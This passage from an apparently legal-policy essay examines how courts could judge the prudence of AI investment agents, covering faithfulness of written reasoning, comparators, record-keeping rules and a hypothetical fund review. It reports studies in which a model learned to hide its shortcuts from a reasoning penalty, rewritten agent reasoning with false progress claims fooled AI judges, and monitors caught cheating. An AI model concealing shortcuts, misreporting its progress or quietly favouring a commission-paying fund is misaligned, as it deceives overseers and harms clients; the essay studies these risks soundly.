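Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing without making the model behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

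Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the signs in its solutions, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A reviewer who counted admissions would have seen a slight improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would have seen a large one, even though the model's conduct had become worse.

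The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Factors other than penalties may also make written reasoning less faithful, as the MONA loan experiment suggested. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which training on correct answers alone reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

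A prudence standard could have the same effect as Google's penalty. A plaintiff's best evidence would be a line of reasoning in which the agent admits that it did not check the fee schedule. If courts find a breach mainly when they see such a line, a deployer can protect itself either by making the agent check the fees or by making it stop writing such lines, and the second may be cheaper. A pension committee's secretary may be similarly tempted to leave out admissions, but a developer can use a single training run to change what every copy of an agent writes.

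Courts could reduce this incentive by basing liability on the agent's failure to check the fee rather than on its admission. An access log can show that the agent never opened the fee schedule, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention this. Courts could also refuse to treat a record that omits such an admission more favorably than one that includes it. Developers would need to be careful with process supervision, because rewarding a model for the steps it writes could teach it to write whatever graders like.

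### Judges who believe the stated reasons

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much an agent's reasoning can sway someone reviewing its work. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 records of AI agents doing tasks on websites, such as shopping and booking, but left every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine AI models then judged whether the agents had completed their tasks.

One agent was supposed to book a stay at a Japanese hot spring from March 30, but it clicked on March 31. The judge detected the mistake and marked the task as failed. The agent's reasoning was then rewritten to include a claim that the system had confirmed the correct date. The same judge marked this version as a success, although the click on March 31 was still in the record.

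False claims of progress had the largest effect. With them, GPT-4o and one other judge passed 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed tasks. Reasoning that sounded more confident raised the share passed by 5 to 10 points, and reasoning rewritten to sound slow and methodical had a relatively small effect. This is mildly reassuring for a prudence standard, because a reviewer can check a false statement of fact more easily than a misleading tone.

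The researchers also warned the judges not to trust the agents' reasoning. The table shows how much the false claims of progress raised the share of failed tasks that each judge marked as successful.

| Judge | Increase without a warning | Increase with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

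Greater skepticism also had a cost, since judges that resisted the false claims better often failed to recognize tasks that agents had really completed.

In a separate experiment, two agents attempted 50 web tasks under different instructions about how to write their reasoning. One reported its problems plainly, and the other described any problem as minor. They succeeded about equally often, but two AI judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

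The experiments did not include human judges, and the AI judges were not the strongest models of late 2026. But people are easily impressed too. Raters in the Good Judgment Project, for example, gave higher marks to longer explanations. A firm with 10,000 trades to review would probably leave most of the reading to an AI model anyway.

### When the reasoning is worth reading

Reading a model's reasoning can still reveal a great deal. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, GPT-4o monitored a stronger model for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o could be far more effective when it read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

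Researchers at Google DeepMind found that a model's written reasoning is more faithful when a task is hard enough to require it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replicated their results with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and their written work shows how they got the answer. A model may likewise have to write down intermediate results when a task needs many steps.

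Models may do so badly on hint tests because they can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, and so without writing anything about the professor. Estimating how fees, taxes and withdrawals will affect a retiree's savings over twenty years takes many steps, and the reasoning will probably show them. But an agent can slightly prefer the fund that pays its developer a commission without working through any steps, so its reasoning may not show that preference. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be better evidence of care than of loyalty.

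Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an agent's written reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A biased choice between several reasonable funds is one such case, because the purchase itself looks normal.

Models are also becoming able to do harder tasks without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI described the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete this way as "greatly expanded". The 2025 findings may therefore be too optimistic about current models, at least for tasks that would now be easy for an investment agent.

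### People misreport their reasons too

Human fiduciaries do not always know why they chose an investment. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, all identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

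People also shape records on purpose. A committee's secretary usually writes the minutes after the meeting and may have a future lawsuit in mind. RJR's letter to employees about the Nabisco sale contained a claim its drafter knew was false.

Courts use records such as minutes despite their flaws, because they can compare them with other evidence. Rejecting an agent's written reasoning merely because it is sometimes unfaithful would be unreasonable, but a reviewer needs to be able to test it about as well as courts can test minutes.

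An agent's reasoning has one advantage over a committee's minutes, which is that the agent writes it before acting. But other people can often testify to what a committee did, while an agent usually works with no one watching. The Quest plaintiffs, for example, could cite a Fidelity representative's email about whether the committee read its materials. Questioning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for a witness, because its answers may also misstate how it decided.

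### Checks that do not rely on the reasoning

Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts cautiously when it investigates why a model misbehaved. Its researchers also compare the model's behavior across similar runs and test whether it changes when they remove part of the situation. Someone reviewing an investment decision can do much the same.

The simplest check is whether the agent opened the sources it relied on. If the agent wrote that it compared three prospectuses, the system that supplied the documents should have a record of three requests. The model that recommended televisions in Greenwood's test would probably have failed this check. A reviewer can also repeat the agent's calculations. If the agent wrote that a portfolio could support a retiree through a 30 percent fall in share prices, the log should contain the test behind that claim, and rerunning it should give the same result.

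The reviewer can test whether the agent used what it opened by rerunning the decision with a stated reason removed. Suppose the agent writes that it chose a fund for its 0.2 percent fee, and it buys the fund in 90 of 100 runs of the original case. The reviewer then raises the fee to 1 percent, changes nothing else, and runs the case another 100 times. The agent still buys the fund in 88 of those runs.

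If p and q are the shares of runs that end in a purchase before and after the change, and n is the number of runs of each version, the margin of error for the difference is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 – p)/n + q(1 – q)/n)

In this example it is about 9 percentage points. The observed difference of 2 points could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the fee affected the decision. A fall in purchases from 90 to 20 would have been good evidence for the stated reason.

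The reviewer can also change something the reasoning does not mention, such as the fund's commission, much as the MONA researchers swapped the loan applicants' nationalities.

Changing a fact to see whether the decision changes can mislead when the agent had more than one sufficient reason. If a fund is both the cheapest and the only one that suits the client's retirement date, the agent may still buy it after the reviewer raises the fee, even though it did consider the fee. The reviewer can remove the reasons in different combinations, but the number of versions to test doubles with each added reason, so five reasons produce 32. The altered case must also be realistic, because an agent that rejects an index fund with a 9 percent fee may be reacting to an apparent error in the data.

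*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* applies a similar idea to the reasoning itself, testing whether individual steps are necessary for the answer and whether they are sufficient to produce it. The method needs only the access that any paying customer has, so an expert witness could use it on a commercial model without the developer's cooperation, as long as the developer still offered that version.

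Reruns show how an agent tends to decide, which can differ from how it decided when it made the purchase that lost the client's money. If changing the fee makes no difference in hundreds of reruns, it probably made no difference to the original purchase. If the agent responds to the fee in only half of the reruns, the reviewer cannot tell from them whether the fee affected the original purchase, and may have only the written reasoning as evidence.

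## Who the agent should be compared with

Whether an agent was careful enough depends on whom the reviewer compares it with. Suppose an agent is choosing a bond fund for a retiree's $100,000. One fund charges an extra 0.5 percent a year, or $500, and discloses the fee only in a footnote. The agent misses the footnote and buys the fund. An ordinary saver would probably have missed it too. A financial adviser might have caught it, and another AI agent might catch it nearly every time.

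A court could choose among four main comparators.

| Comparator | What a reviewer would expect in this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prudent person | A comparison of the fees in the funds' summaries | Too forgiving of mistakes that professionals avoid |
| A human professional in the field | A close reading of the documents for a shortlist of funds | May be too easy for software that can read hundreds of pages in minutes |
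| A typical agent of the same kind | Whatever most investment agents do, even if most skip footnotes | Too forgiving of faults that most agents share |
| The best agent available at reasonable cost | Every check that such an agent would make and that is worth its price | Harder to know in advance, and changes with each new model |

### How the law raises the standard for skill

The AI AGENT Act's "ordinarily prudent person" is the least demanding of these. Investment law usually expects more. ERISA sets a minimum by comparing every fiduciary with someone "familiar with such matters", whatever the fiduciary's own experience.

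Other rules raise the standard for people with greater ability. Section 8.08 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Desai and Riedl quote, requires the care, competence and diligence "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". An agent with special skills or knowledge must act with the care appropriate to that expertise. UPIA has a similar rule for trustees, which also covers those appointed because they claimed special skill. A firm that advertises its AI agent as an expert bond analyst could therefore hardly ask a court to compare the agent with an ordinary saver.

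Special skill is harder to define for software. An analyst has only so many hours in a day, while an agent's diligence depends partly on settings the deployer controls, such as which model it uses and how many documents it opens. An agent could always read one more document, so a court cannot require it to do everything it is capable of and has to consider the cost.

Judge Learned Hand put that comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss it would prevent, P, times the size of that loss, L:

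B < P × L

Suppose one fund in 20 has a hidden charge like the one in the footnote. A typical agent misses 5 percent of these charges, and a better agent misses 1 percent but costs $3 more per decision. Switching to the better agent lowers the chance of buying a fund with an unnoticed charge by 0.2 percentage points. The charge would cost the retiree about $5,000 over ten years, so the better agent saves $10 on average, which is more than the extra $3. For a client with $10,000, it would save only $1. The cheaper agent could therefore be good enough for the small account but not for the large one.

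### Abbott's reasonable computer

If agents outperform people at a task, human fiduciaries may also have to meet a higher standard. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that courts should eventually judge people by what a computer would have done.

The argument starts from the rule that people with less ability are held to the same standard as everyone else. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case, the court rejected the defense's argument that it was unfair to hold a man of below-average intelligence to the standard of an ordinary person. Drivers generally cannot excuse an accident by pointing to their slow reflexes, and Abbott thinks all human drivers will be in the same position once computers drive more safely than any of them.

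In Abbott's example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour, and the driver hits the child. If the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software is driving, the driver is liable, even if no reasonable human could have stopped in time. The injured person would first have to show that the driver could practicably have used a computer. The standard would not apply if no suitable computer existed, the driver could not get one, it cost too much, or there was another overriding reason to rely on a person, such as a regulation.

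Abbott proposes that a computer's supplier remain strictly liable until it shows that the computer is safer than a reasonable person. A court would then compare the computer's acts with a reasonable person's, and later with a reasonable computer's. The purpose, which Abbott (2020) restates in *Reasonable Robots*, is to encourage automation that prevents accidents. The original article leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary, average or safest technology.

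Abbott would not hold a computer to a higher standard than a person doing the same task. This conflicts with the special-skill rule, which requires fiduciaries with special skills to use them. The special-skill rule suits investment agents better because clients choose and pay for an agent's abilities, while a pedestrian does not choose the car that hits them.

Under a computer standard, a trustee could be imprudent for declining to use an agent. A trustee who read the bond fund's documents by hand and missed the footnote might be liable if a cheap agent would have found it. This would be a big change for family trusts, where UPIA compares an inexperienced relative with other prudent amateurs. The relative could do everything an amateur can and still be liable. But if a suitable agent costs only a few dollars, it is reasonable to expect the relative to use one for this kind of check.

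Abbott also considers a simpler rule, under which a driver is careless for not using a computer. But computers may be better overall and still worse in some conditions. A self-driving car might be ten times safer than a human driver in general but only half as safe on ice. Under the simpler rule, a careful driver who skids on black ice would be liable for choosing to drive, even though the computer would probably have crashed too. Comparing the driver with a computer on the same ice avoids this result.

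A trustee may likewise know that a widow plans to sell her house and move in with her daughter, while an agent sees only her account. If the trustee invests with that move in mind and the fund falls, it should not count against the trustee that agents usually build better portfolios. The right comparison can also differ between parts of one decision. Agents may be better than professionals at finding footnotes and worse at working out what a client needs, and Wang's tests showed no sign that they are good at picking shares. A court could expect an agent to read documents as well as other agents do and to understand the client as well as a human adviser would.

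Abbott's driving example compares results, because a tester can measure on a track whether a car stops in time. For an investment, the court should ask what the comparator would have investigated and chosen with the information available on the day of the decision, not what it would have earned.

A reviewer could find out what a prudent agent would have done by running the comparator on the same case, provided its training data ended before the outcome was known. If the comparator buys the fund in 30 of 100 runs, a prudent agent "could have" bought the fund but probably "would not have". The judges in *Tatum* disagreed over which of these two tests, "could have" or "would have", to apply. With human fiduciaries, a court has to estimate such proportions from expert testimony.

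### Spence v. American Airlines

Section 8.08 refers to the care that agents "normally" exercise, which can lead courts to treat common practice as the standard. *Spence v. American Airlines* shows how much that standard can protect a defendant. The asset manager BlackRock ran index funds for the airline's retirement plans, which had about $11 billion invested with it at the end of 2022, and voted the shares those funds held. The plaintiff argued that BlackRock used these votes to pursue environmental and social goals at participants' expense and that the airline did nothing about it.

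The airline's benefits committee never discussed BlackRock's voting at a meeting during the period the lawsuit covered. Its staff also failed to act when BlackRock, alone among the plans' managers, did not submit quarterly statements its contract required.

In January 2025, after a four-day trial, a federal court in Texas nevertheless ruled that the airline had met its duty of prudence. A consultant testified for the defense that the airline's monitoring matched and sometimes exceeded what large plans normally did. The plaintiff could not name any fiduciary with a more rigorous process. The plaintiff's own expert, who had served on a 401(k) committee, could not recall that committee ever discussing how a manager voted. The court decided the claim on this evidence because it considered prudence "inherently comparative".

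The court disliked its own conclusion and complained about "powerful repeat players who rig the standard of care" (quoted in Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026, *Spence v. American Airlines*). It did find a breach of loyalty, and considered other fiduciaries' conduct irrelevant to that question. BlackRock owned more than 5 percent of the airline's shares and about $400 million of its debt, and the court found that the airline had let this relationship influence how it oversaw the plans.

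In September 2025 the court awarded no damages, because the plaintiff had not shown that the disloyalty caused a loss. It did issue an injunction that requires the airline, among other things, to appoint at least two independent committee members for five years. On February 10, 2026, the court refused to reconsider, clarified the injunction and awarded the plaintiff's lawyers about $4.6 million. Martin and colleagues note that other courts may take a different view of environmental and social investing. The prudence ruling doesn't depend on how a court views such investing, and it is more striking because the court believed the common practice was harming participants.

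The court probably gave custom too much weight. ERISA holds fiduciaries to the standard of a prudent person, who need not be a typical one. Ayres and Curtis found a dominated fund on more than half of the 401(k) menus they studied, so a committee that offered one could truthfully have said it was following common practice.

### The T.J. Hooper

Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held that an industry cannot set its own standard of care. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of strengthening winds, but the tugs' radios, which belonged to the crew, were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter that day, and one of the tug masters said he would have done the same if he had received the evening forecast.

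Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand still held the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave warnings that the crew could not get any other way.

Hand also had a narrower basis for the decision. He found no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not, so a court could at least say that the more careful owners were right. The plaintiff in *Spence* could not point to a more careful fiduciary and would have needed Hand's broader principle, which did not bind the Texas court because *The T.J. Hooper* is a shipping case from another circuit.

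### When many agents share a model

Custom is useful evidence when many people have arrived at it independently. Suppose 50 firms offer investment agents, and 45 of the agents accept a property fund's own valuation without checking it. If each firm had studied the question, their agreement would suggest that the check is not worth making. But if 40 of the agents run on the same model, the agreement may come from one developer's training choices. Models from different developers can also share errors, as the World Cup forecasts showed.

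A developer could also change the custom overnight by updating its model. If the model had a fault, most agents would share it, and each deployer could defend its own agent by pointing out that the others did the same thing. The *Spence* court had a similar worry about BlackRock, which helped set the industry's practices and was one of the largest shareholders in the consulting firm that monitored it for the airline.

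Agreement among deployers is better evidence of prudence when it concerns something each deployer decides for itself, such as the largest trade an agent may make without approval. A court should therefore find out where a common practice came from before relying on it.

Deployers can reply that they are able to learn in advance what other firms do, but not what a judge will consider ideal in hindsight. A custom may also have good reasons behind it that a judge doesn't see. For example, firms might skip a check because it raises so many false alarms that it wastes clients' money.

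A court could meet most of this objection by requiring the client to identify a particular precaution that was available, affordable and known to work when the agent made its decision. The radios in *The T.J. Hooper* would meet this test, because the tugs' owner could have learned before the gale that they were available, cheap and useful. Under this test, following custom would count in the deployer's favor but would not be a complete defense.

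### Published baselines

Published baselines would give deployers more warning than a judge's opinion and be harder for a few companies to control than custom. An independent body could give the same set of cases to qualified professionals working under normal time limits and to widely available agents. For each task, it would publish how often each group found the important facts and what each case cost. Cheong and colleagues doubted that agents could meet a duty of care partly because no such baseline exists.

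A court could treat the professionals' performance as the minimum and expect more where affordable agents do better. When the complaint is about one mistake, the most useful figure is how often the professionals or agents used for comparison catch that kind of problem. If 99 percent of them find a charge in a footnote, missing it is good evidence of carelessness, but the client has a much weaker case if half of them miss it.

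Testers would need about 430 unrelated cases for each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 90 percent success rate from a 95 percent one. That is practical for finding fees, where each case has a clear answer. It is harder for judging whether a portfolio suits a client, because professionals often disagree. The baseline for that task might include only the facts that all of them thought necessary to check.

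The testers would have to keep the cases private so that developers could not train models on them, and repeat the tests as new agents came out. Each set of results should carry a date, so that a court does not hold a trade made in March to the standard of an agent that first became available in September.

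## What records a prudence standard would demand of an agent

To judge whether an agent's trade in March was prudent, a reviewer needs a record of what the agent knew at the time. Human fiduciaries already keep several kinds of records, though the law requires fewer of them than one might expect.

### What fiduciaries keep now

Many pension committees keep an investment policy statement, minutes of their meetings and reports from their consultants. In *Quest*, a committee won because it had records like these, even though its members had forgotten the details. ERISA does not expressly require a committee to produce any of these records.

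ERISA's main retention rule, section 107, concerns the reports that plans file with the government. Whoever files a report must keep the records needed to verify it, such as worksheets, receipts and resolutions, for at least six years. A committee could comply with the rule without writing down why it chose a fund.

SEC rule 204-2 requires registered investment advisers to keep their written communications about recommendations and advice, along with a memorandum of every order they place. The memorandum must identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade and the person who placed the order. Firms must keep most of these records for five years after the end of the fiscal year in which they made the last entry, with the first two years in their own office. The rule is written for trades recommended by a person, so it is unclear whom a firm should name when an AI agent chose the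 investment. The rule also does not require firms to list the options they rejected.

These retention periods can be too short. Participants can generally sue under ERISA until six years after a breach, or three years after they learn of it if that is sooner. But under *Tibble*, failing to remove a bad fund can be a new breach. A lawsuit in year twelve may therefore challenge a decision made in year seven to keep a fund, and a court would want to know why the committee bought it. It would make sense to keep purchase records for as long as the plan holds the investment and for six years afterwards, although no current rule requires this.

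Trust law requires trustees to keep good records, and a court may resolve doubts against a trustee who has not done so. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, they could resolve doubts against a deployer that saved no records.

### The Labor Department's proposed safe harbor

In March 2026 the Department of Labor proposed a safe harbor for fiduciaries who choose investments for the menu of a 401(k) or similar plan. To qualify, they would have to consider six factors "objectively, thoroughly, and analytically" and reach a conclusion on each one that applies. A court should then presume that their judgment on those factors was prudent and give it significant deference.

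| Factor | What the fiduciary must decide | One of the proposal's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether the expected return, after fees and allowing for risk, serves the plan's purposes better than or as well as similar investments | A committee with a young workforce may rely mostly on ten-year results |
| Fees | Whether the fees are appropriate for what the investment offers | Buying an expensive share class when an identical cheaper one is available does not qualify |
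| Liquidity | Whether the plan and its participants can get cash when they need it | A fund that lets plans withdraw money only once a quarter can qualify |
| Valuation | Whether the investment can be valued accurately and on time | Relying on a manager's own valuation of assets bought from the manager's affiliate does not qualify |
| Benchmark | Whether there is a comparator with similar strategies, aims and risks | Comparing a target-date fund with an index of large US companies does not qualify if closer matches are available |
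| Complexity | Whether the fiduciary understands the investment or needs help | Paying for personalized portfolios but giving the service only each employee's age does not qualify |

In the share-class example, the fiduciary did some research but still failed. A company's human resources director subscribed to an independent rating service and picked a highly rated fund. But the service rated whole funds, not their share classes, and the director never compared the classes' fees. An agent that relied on the same ratings would make the same mistake. A trustee could also easily repeat the failure in the last example by subscribing to a sophisticated AI agent and telling it nothing about the beneficiary except her age.

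In the quarterly withdrawal example, a committee is considering a fund that holds some private assets, which do not trade on an exchange and can be slow to sell. The fund's manager states in writing that the fund can generally sell these assets on a schedule that matches plans' withdrawal rights. Plans may withdraw once a quarter, and the fund sets no other specific limits. The manager also states that the fund has a program for managing liquidity risk much like the one the law requires of mutual funds. Individual employees can still take money out daily.

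The committee reads these statements critically, makes sure it understands them, and consults an adviser who is also an ERISA fiduciary. It has no reason to doubt what the manager says. It then weighs the plan's particular needs, including the need for good returns, and decides that the withdrawal terms are suitable. The Department would treat the committee as having met its duty of prudence on liquidity.

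Much of the evidence in this example comes from a manager who wants the plan's money. The committee protects employees by reading that evidence critically, which is also the step an AI agent could most easily fake. Any agent can retrieve the manager's statement and write that it reviewed the statement critically.

The proposal does not require the committee to write anything down, and the committee can do its own checks instead of obtaining written statements. The Department expects service providers to collect extra documents for about 23,700 plans a year, at 15 minutes per plan and a total cost of about $1.1 million, or less than $50 per plan. But a presumption is of little use to a fiduciary who cannot prove the investigation took place. The Department says that a fiduciary who can "actively demonstrate that compliance" should be able to rely on the presumption in court.

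The safe harbor has other limits. It covers choosing an investment but not monitoring it, which the Department plans to address in separate guidance, and it does not change the duty of loyalty. It also applies to each factor separately, so a committee could earn deference on fees and still lose on valuation. Courts also might not accept the presumption. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Department hopes judges will find its reasoning persuasive under an older doctrine, but acknowledges that the Fifth Circuit has questioned whether that doctrine still applies.

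Much of the dispute over the proposal concerns private assets. Antonelli (2026), in *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?*, supports the proposal, arguing that it gives fiduciaries clearer legal footing to evaluate such investments. Sagalow (2026), in *CFPs, asset managers spar over DOL's 401(k) rule*, reports that financial planners and asset managers clashed in the public comments. Salon's *Wall Street wants to change the rules for your 401(k)* (2026) presents the change as one the financial industry wants. The Department predicts in its own analysis that the rule would shift revenue to private equity firms, hedge funds and insurers from firms that sell stocks and bonds.

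The proposal is also a less demanding guide to careful investigation than its list of factors suggests. In one example, a committee may choose the most expensive of five similar index funds for its better customer service. The highest and lowest fees differ by a quarter of one basis point, or $2.50 a year on $100,000, so the example does not help a committee decide when a fee is too high. The proposal also lets fiduciaries estimate risk and return from past performance, although the Department warns in the same document that private assets can look artificially stable because managers estimate their value only occasionally.

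The final rule reached the White House for review on November 5, 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026). The text had not been released four days later, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December, so the six factors may still change.

Even if its provisions survive, the rule would not directly protect an AI agent that trades for a family trust, because it covers only the choice of investments for a retirement plan's menu. A pension committee could use an agent for research, but the committee would still have to understand the results.

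### Logging rules for AI systems

Lawmakers have instead approached AI records by requiring logs of what a system does. According to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, the AI AGENT Act would require agents to record their actions in real time and give the records to the user, unless the user has told the agent to delete them. Recording in real time makes it harder for anyone to change the account after a loss to make the decision look better.

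The right to delete records protects users' privacy but could harm people the user is supposed to serve. A trustee who uses an agent could order it to delete records that the beneficiary would need in court. Trust law would still require the trustee to keep records, but the evidence would already be gone.

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

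These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI built into products has until August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, but not in choosing investments, so most investment agents would probably remain outside the rules.

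Six months is also far too short for investing. A fund that an agent buys today may not get into trouble for two years, and by then a deployer that kept logs for only the minimum period would no longer have the logs from the purchase.

### What a log of actions leaves out

Suppose an agent's log shows that it opened the fact sheets of three funds, requested a price and bought shares in the first. The agent could have left this log after comparing the funds' fees and deciding against keeping the money in cash because the beneficiary would not need it for ten years, or after simply picking the first fund on the list.

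A log is weak evidence of what an agent considered, because it has no entry for an option the agent considered without a search. Keeping the current investment is usually the most important alternative, and an agent can dismiss it without looking anything up.

ERISA's investment regulation requires a fiduciary to compare an investment with reasonably available alternatives of similar risk, so the options an agent rejected are central to judging its prudence. The agent's written reasoning may mention these options, but it does not always reflect how the agent decided. A reviewer therefore needs to check the reasoning against the agent's log, and also needs the reasoning to interpret that log.

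### The decision file

A decision file collects these records for one decision. No current law requires the whole file. The table separates existing US legal duties from records that a prudence standard would plausibly require.

| Item | What the file should contain | What comes from law and what is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and limits | The client's aims, cash needs and time horizon, and the limits on the agent's authority | UPIA requires a trustee who delegates to set suitable terms. Saving the version in force for each decision is inferred. |
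| Model version and instructions | The exact model, its settings and the full instructions from the deployer and the user | FINRA suggests recording the model version. The rest is inferred. |
| Information available | Copies of the documents and prices the agent received, with the time it received them | UPIA and ERISA judge decisions by the circumstances at the time. Saving copies is inferred. |
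| Alternatives | The serious options, including making no change, and why the agent rejected each one | ERISA's regulation requires the comparison. Recording it is inferred. |
| Reasons | A short statement of the facts that decided the choice, plus the written reasoning if available | The law requires appropriate consideration. Writing down the reasons is inferred. |
| Forecasts | Probabilities for the outcomes that matter most, with dates | Inferred. ERISA requires fiduciaries to weigh risk and return but not to state probabilities. |
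| Tool calls | Every search, document request, calculation and order, with the response | Rule 204-2 requires registered advisers to record orders. The AI AGENT Act would require records of actions. The rest is inferred. |
| Approvals | Who or what approved the decision, and what they saw before approving it | Rule 204-2 requires the names of those who recommended and placed an order. The rest is inferred. |
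| Triggers for review | Events that should make the agent or trustee look again | UPIA and ERISA require monitoring. Naming the events in advance is inferred. |

The deployer's systems should record the model version, the documents and the tool calls without the agent's help, so that the agent cannot claim to have opened something it did not. The agent has to supply the alternatives, reasons and forecasts, and it should do so before it places the order.

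The deployer should then seal the file. A common method is to compute a short digital fingerprint from the file's contents and store it with an outside company. If anyone later changes a word, the fingerprint will no longer match. A match proves only that nobody has altered the file since, not that its contents were true.

Probabilities are the least familiar part of the record, but they make an agent's reasons easier to check. An agent that writes "the risk of a large loss is low" could mean 1 percent or 20 percent. If it writes 4 percent, a reviewer can compare that number with the evidence the agent had.

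### A hypothetical example: the private credit fund

In this invented example, a family trust holds $1 million and pays $40,000 a year towards the living costs of a 68-year-old woman. Her nephew will receive whatever remains after her death. The trustee has hired a firm whose AI agent manages the investments. The agent may put up to 20 percent of the trust into assets that it cannot sell within a week.

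The agent moves $150,000 from a bond fund into a private credit fund, which lends to companies that might otherwise borrow from banks. The fund allows withdrawals once a quarter. Two years later, the trust has lost 30 percent of its investment, or $45,000, even counting the interest the fund paid, and the nephew complains.

To guard against outcome bias, the firm gives the file to an outside reviewer without saying how the purchase turned out. A reviewer who receives a single file might guess that it concerns a loss, so an assistant mixes it with nine files for similar purchases, most of which turned out well. The assistant also removes everything dated after the purchase.

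The reviewer first checks the purchase against the mandate. It is within the 20 percent limit, and the trust still has $130,000 in cash and short-term bonds, enough for more than three years of payments. The agent recorded two main alternatives: buying a fund of publicly traded high-yield bonds or keeping the existing bond fund. It preferred the private credit fund because its expected return was higher and its value had been half as volatile as the high-yield bond fund's. The agent estimated a 4 percent chance of losing more than 20 percent within three years.

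The tool calls match most of this account. The agent opened the fund's fee schedule, audited accounts and withdrawal terms. But it took the volatility figure directly from the fund's fact sheet, which makes the second reason suspect.

The fund's returns look smooth because its manager updates the estimated value of the loans slowly. If each reported return is a mixture of the true return and the previous reported return, a reviewer can estimate the true volatility from the correlation, ρ, between one quarter's reported return and the next:

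True volatility = reported volatility × √((1 + ρ) / (1 – ρ))

The fund reported a volatility of 4 percent a year, and ρ was 0.6. The square root is 2, so the true volatility was about 8 percent, the same as that of the high-yield bonds. The agent had all the quarterly returns and could have made this correction in seconds.

The reviewer reruns the decision with the original model, instructions and settings to see whether the mistake mattered. The agent has no internet access, and each document request returns the copy saved on the day of the purchase. In 100 unchanged runs, the agent buys the fund 94 times, and the median purchase is $150,000. When the reviewer adds the corrected volatility, the agent still buys in 90 runs, but the median purchase falls to $80,000. The mistake probably did not cause the agent to choose the fund, but it made the investment almost twice as large.

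This shows what the same agent would have done with better information. To find out what a prudent agent would have done, the reviewer runs three comparator agents whose training data ended before the purchase. They detect the smoothing in most runs and typically invest between $60,000 and $90,000. The reviewer concludes that buying the fund was reasonable but that investing $150,000 in it was careless.

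Frozen information causes a problem when the agent in a rerun requests a document that the original agent never opened, because the file has no copy. If the agent requests the fund's record of unpaid loans in 12 of the 100 runs, the reviewer has to find a version from the right date or report those runs separately. Telling the agent that the document does not exist could change its decision.

According to the file, the agent was also supposed to review the investment if more than 4 percent of the fund's loans became overdue. Ten months after the purchase, the fund reported that 6 percent were overdue. The agent's later log shows that it never opened that report.

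The reviewer judges this as a separate decision, using only the information available at ten months and still without knowing the result. When the comparators see the report, they ask for the money back in most runs. At that point the fund was still paying withdrawals in full, at 5 percent below the purchase price.

The assistant now reveals the loss. If a court accepted the reviewer's conclusions, it could divide the $45,000 as follows, not counting what the money would have earned elsewhere.

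| Part of the loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investing too much | 30% of the extra $70,000 | $21,000 |
| Missing the review | A further 25% of the purchase price on the remaining $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Ordinary investment loss | 5% of $80,000 | $4,000 |

If the agent had corrected the volatility figure, found good reasons to invest $150,000 anyway, and reviewed the overdue loans before deciding to stay invested, the trust might have had to bear the whole loss. The reruns alone cannot settle this because the comparators could share a fault. A person would still have to decide whether the comparators' choices were prudent.

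### Volume, privacy and litigation

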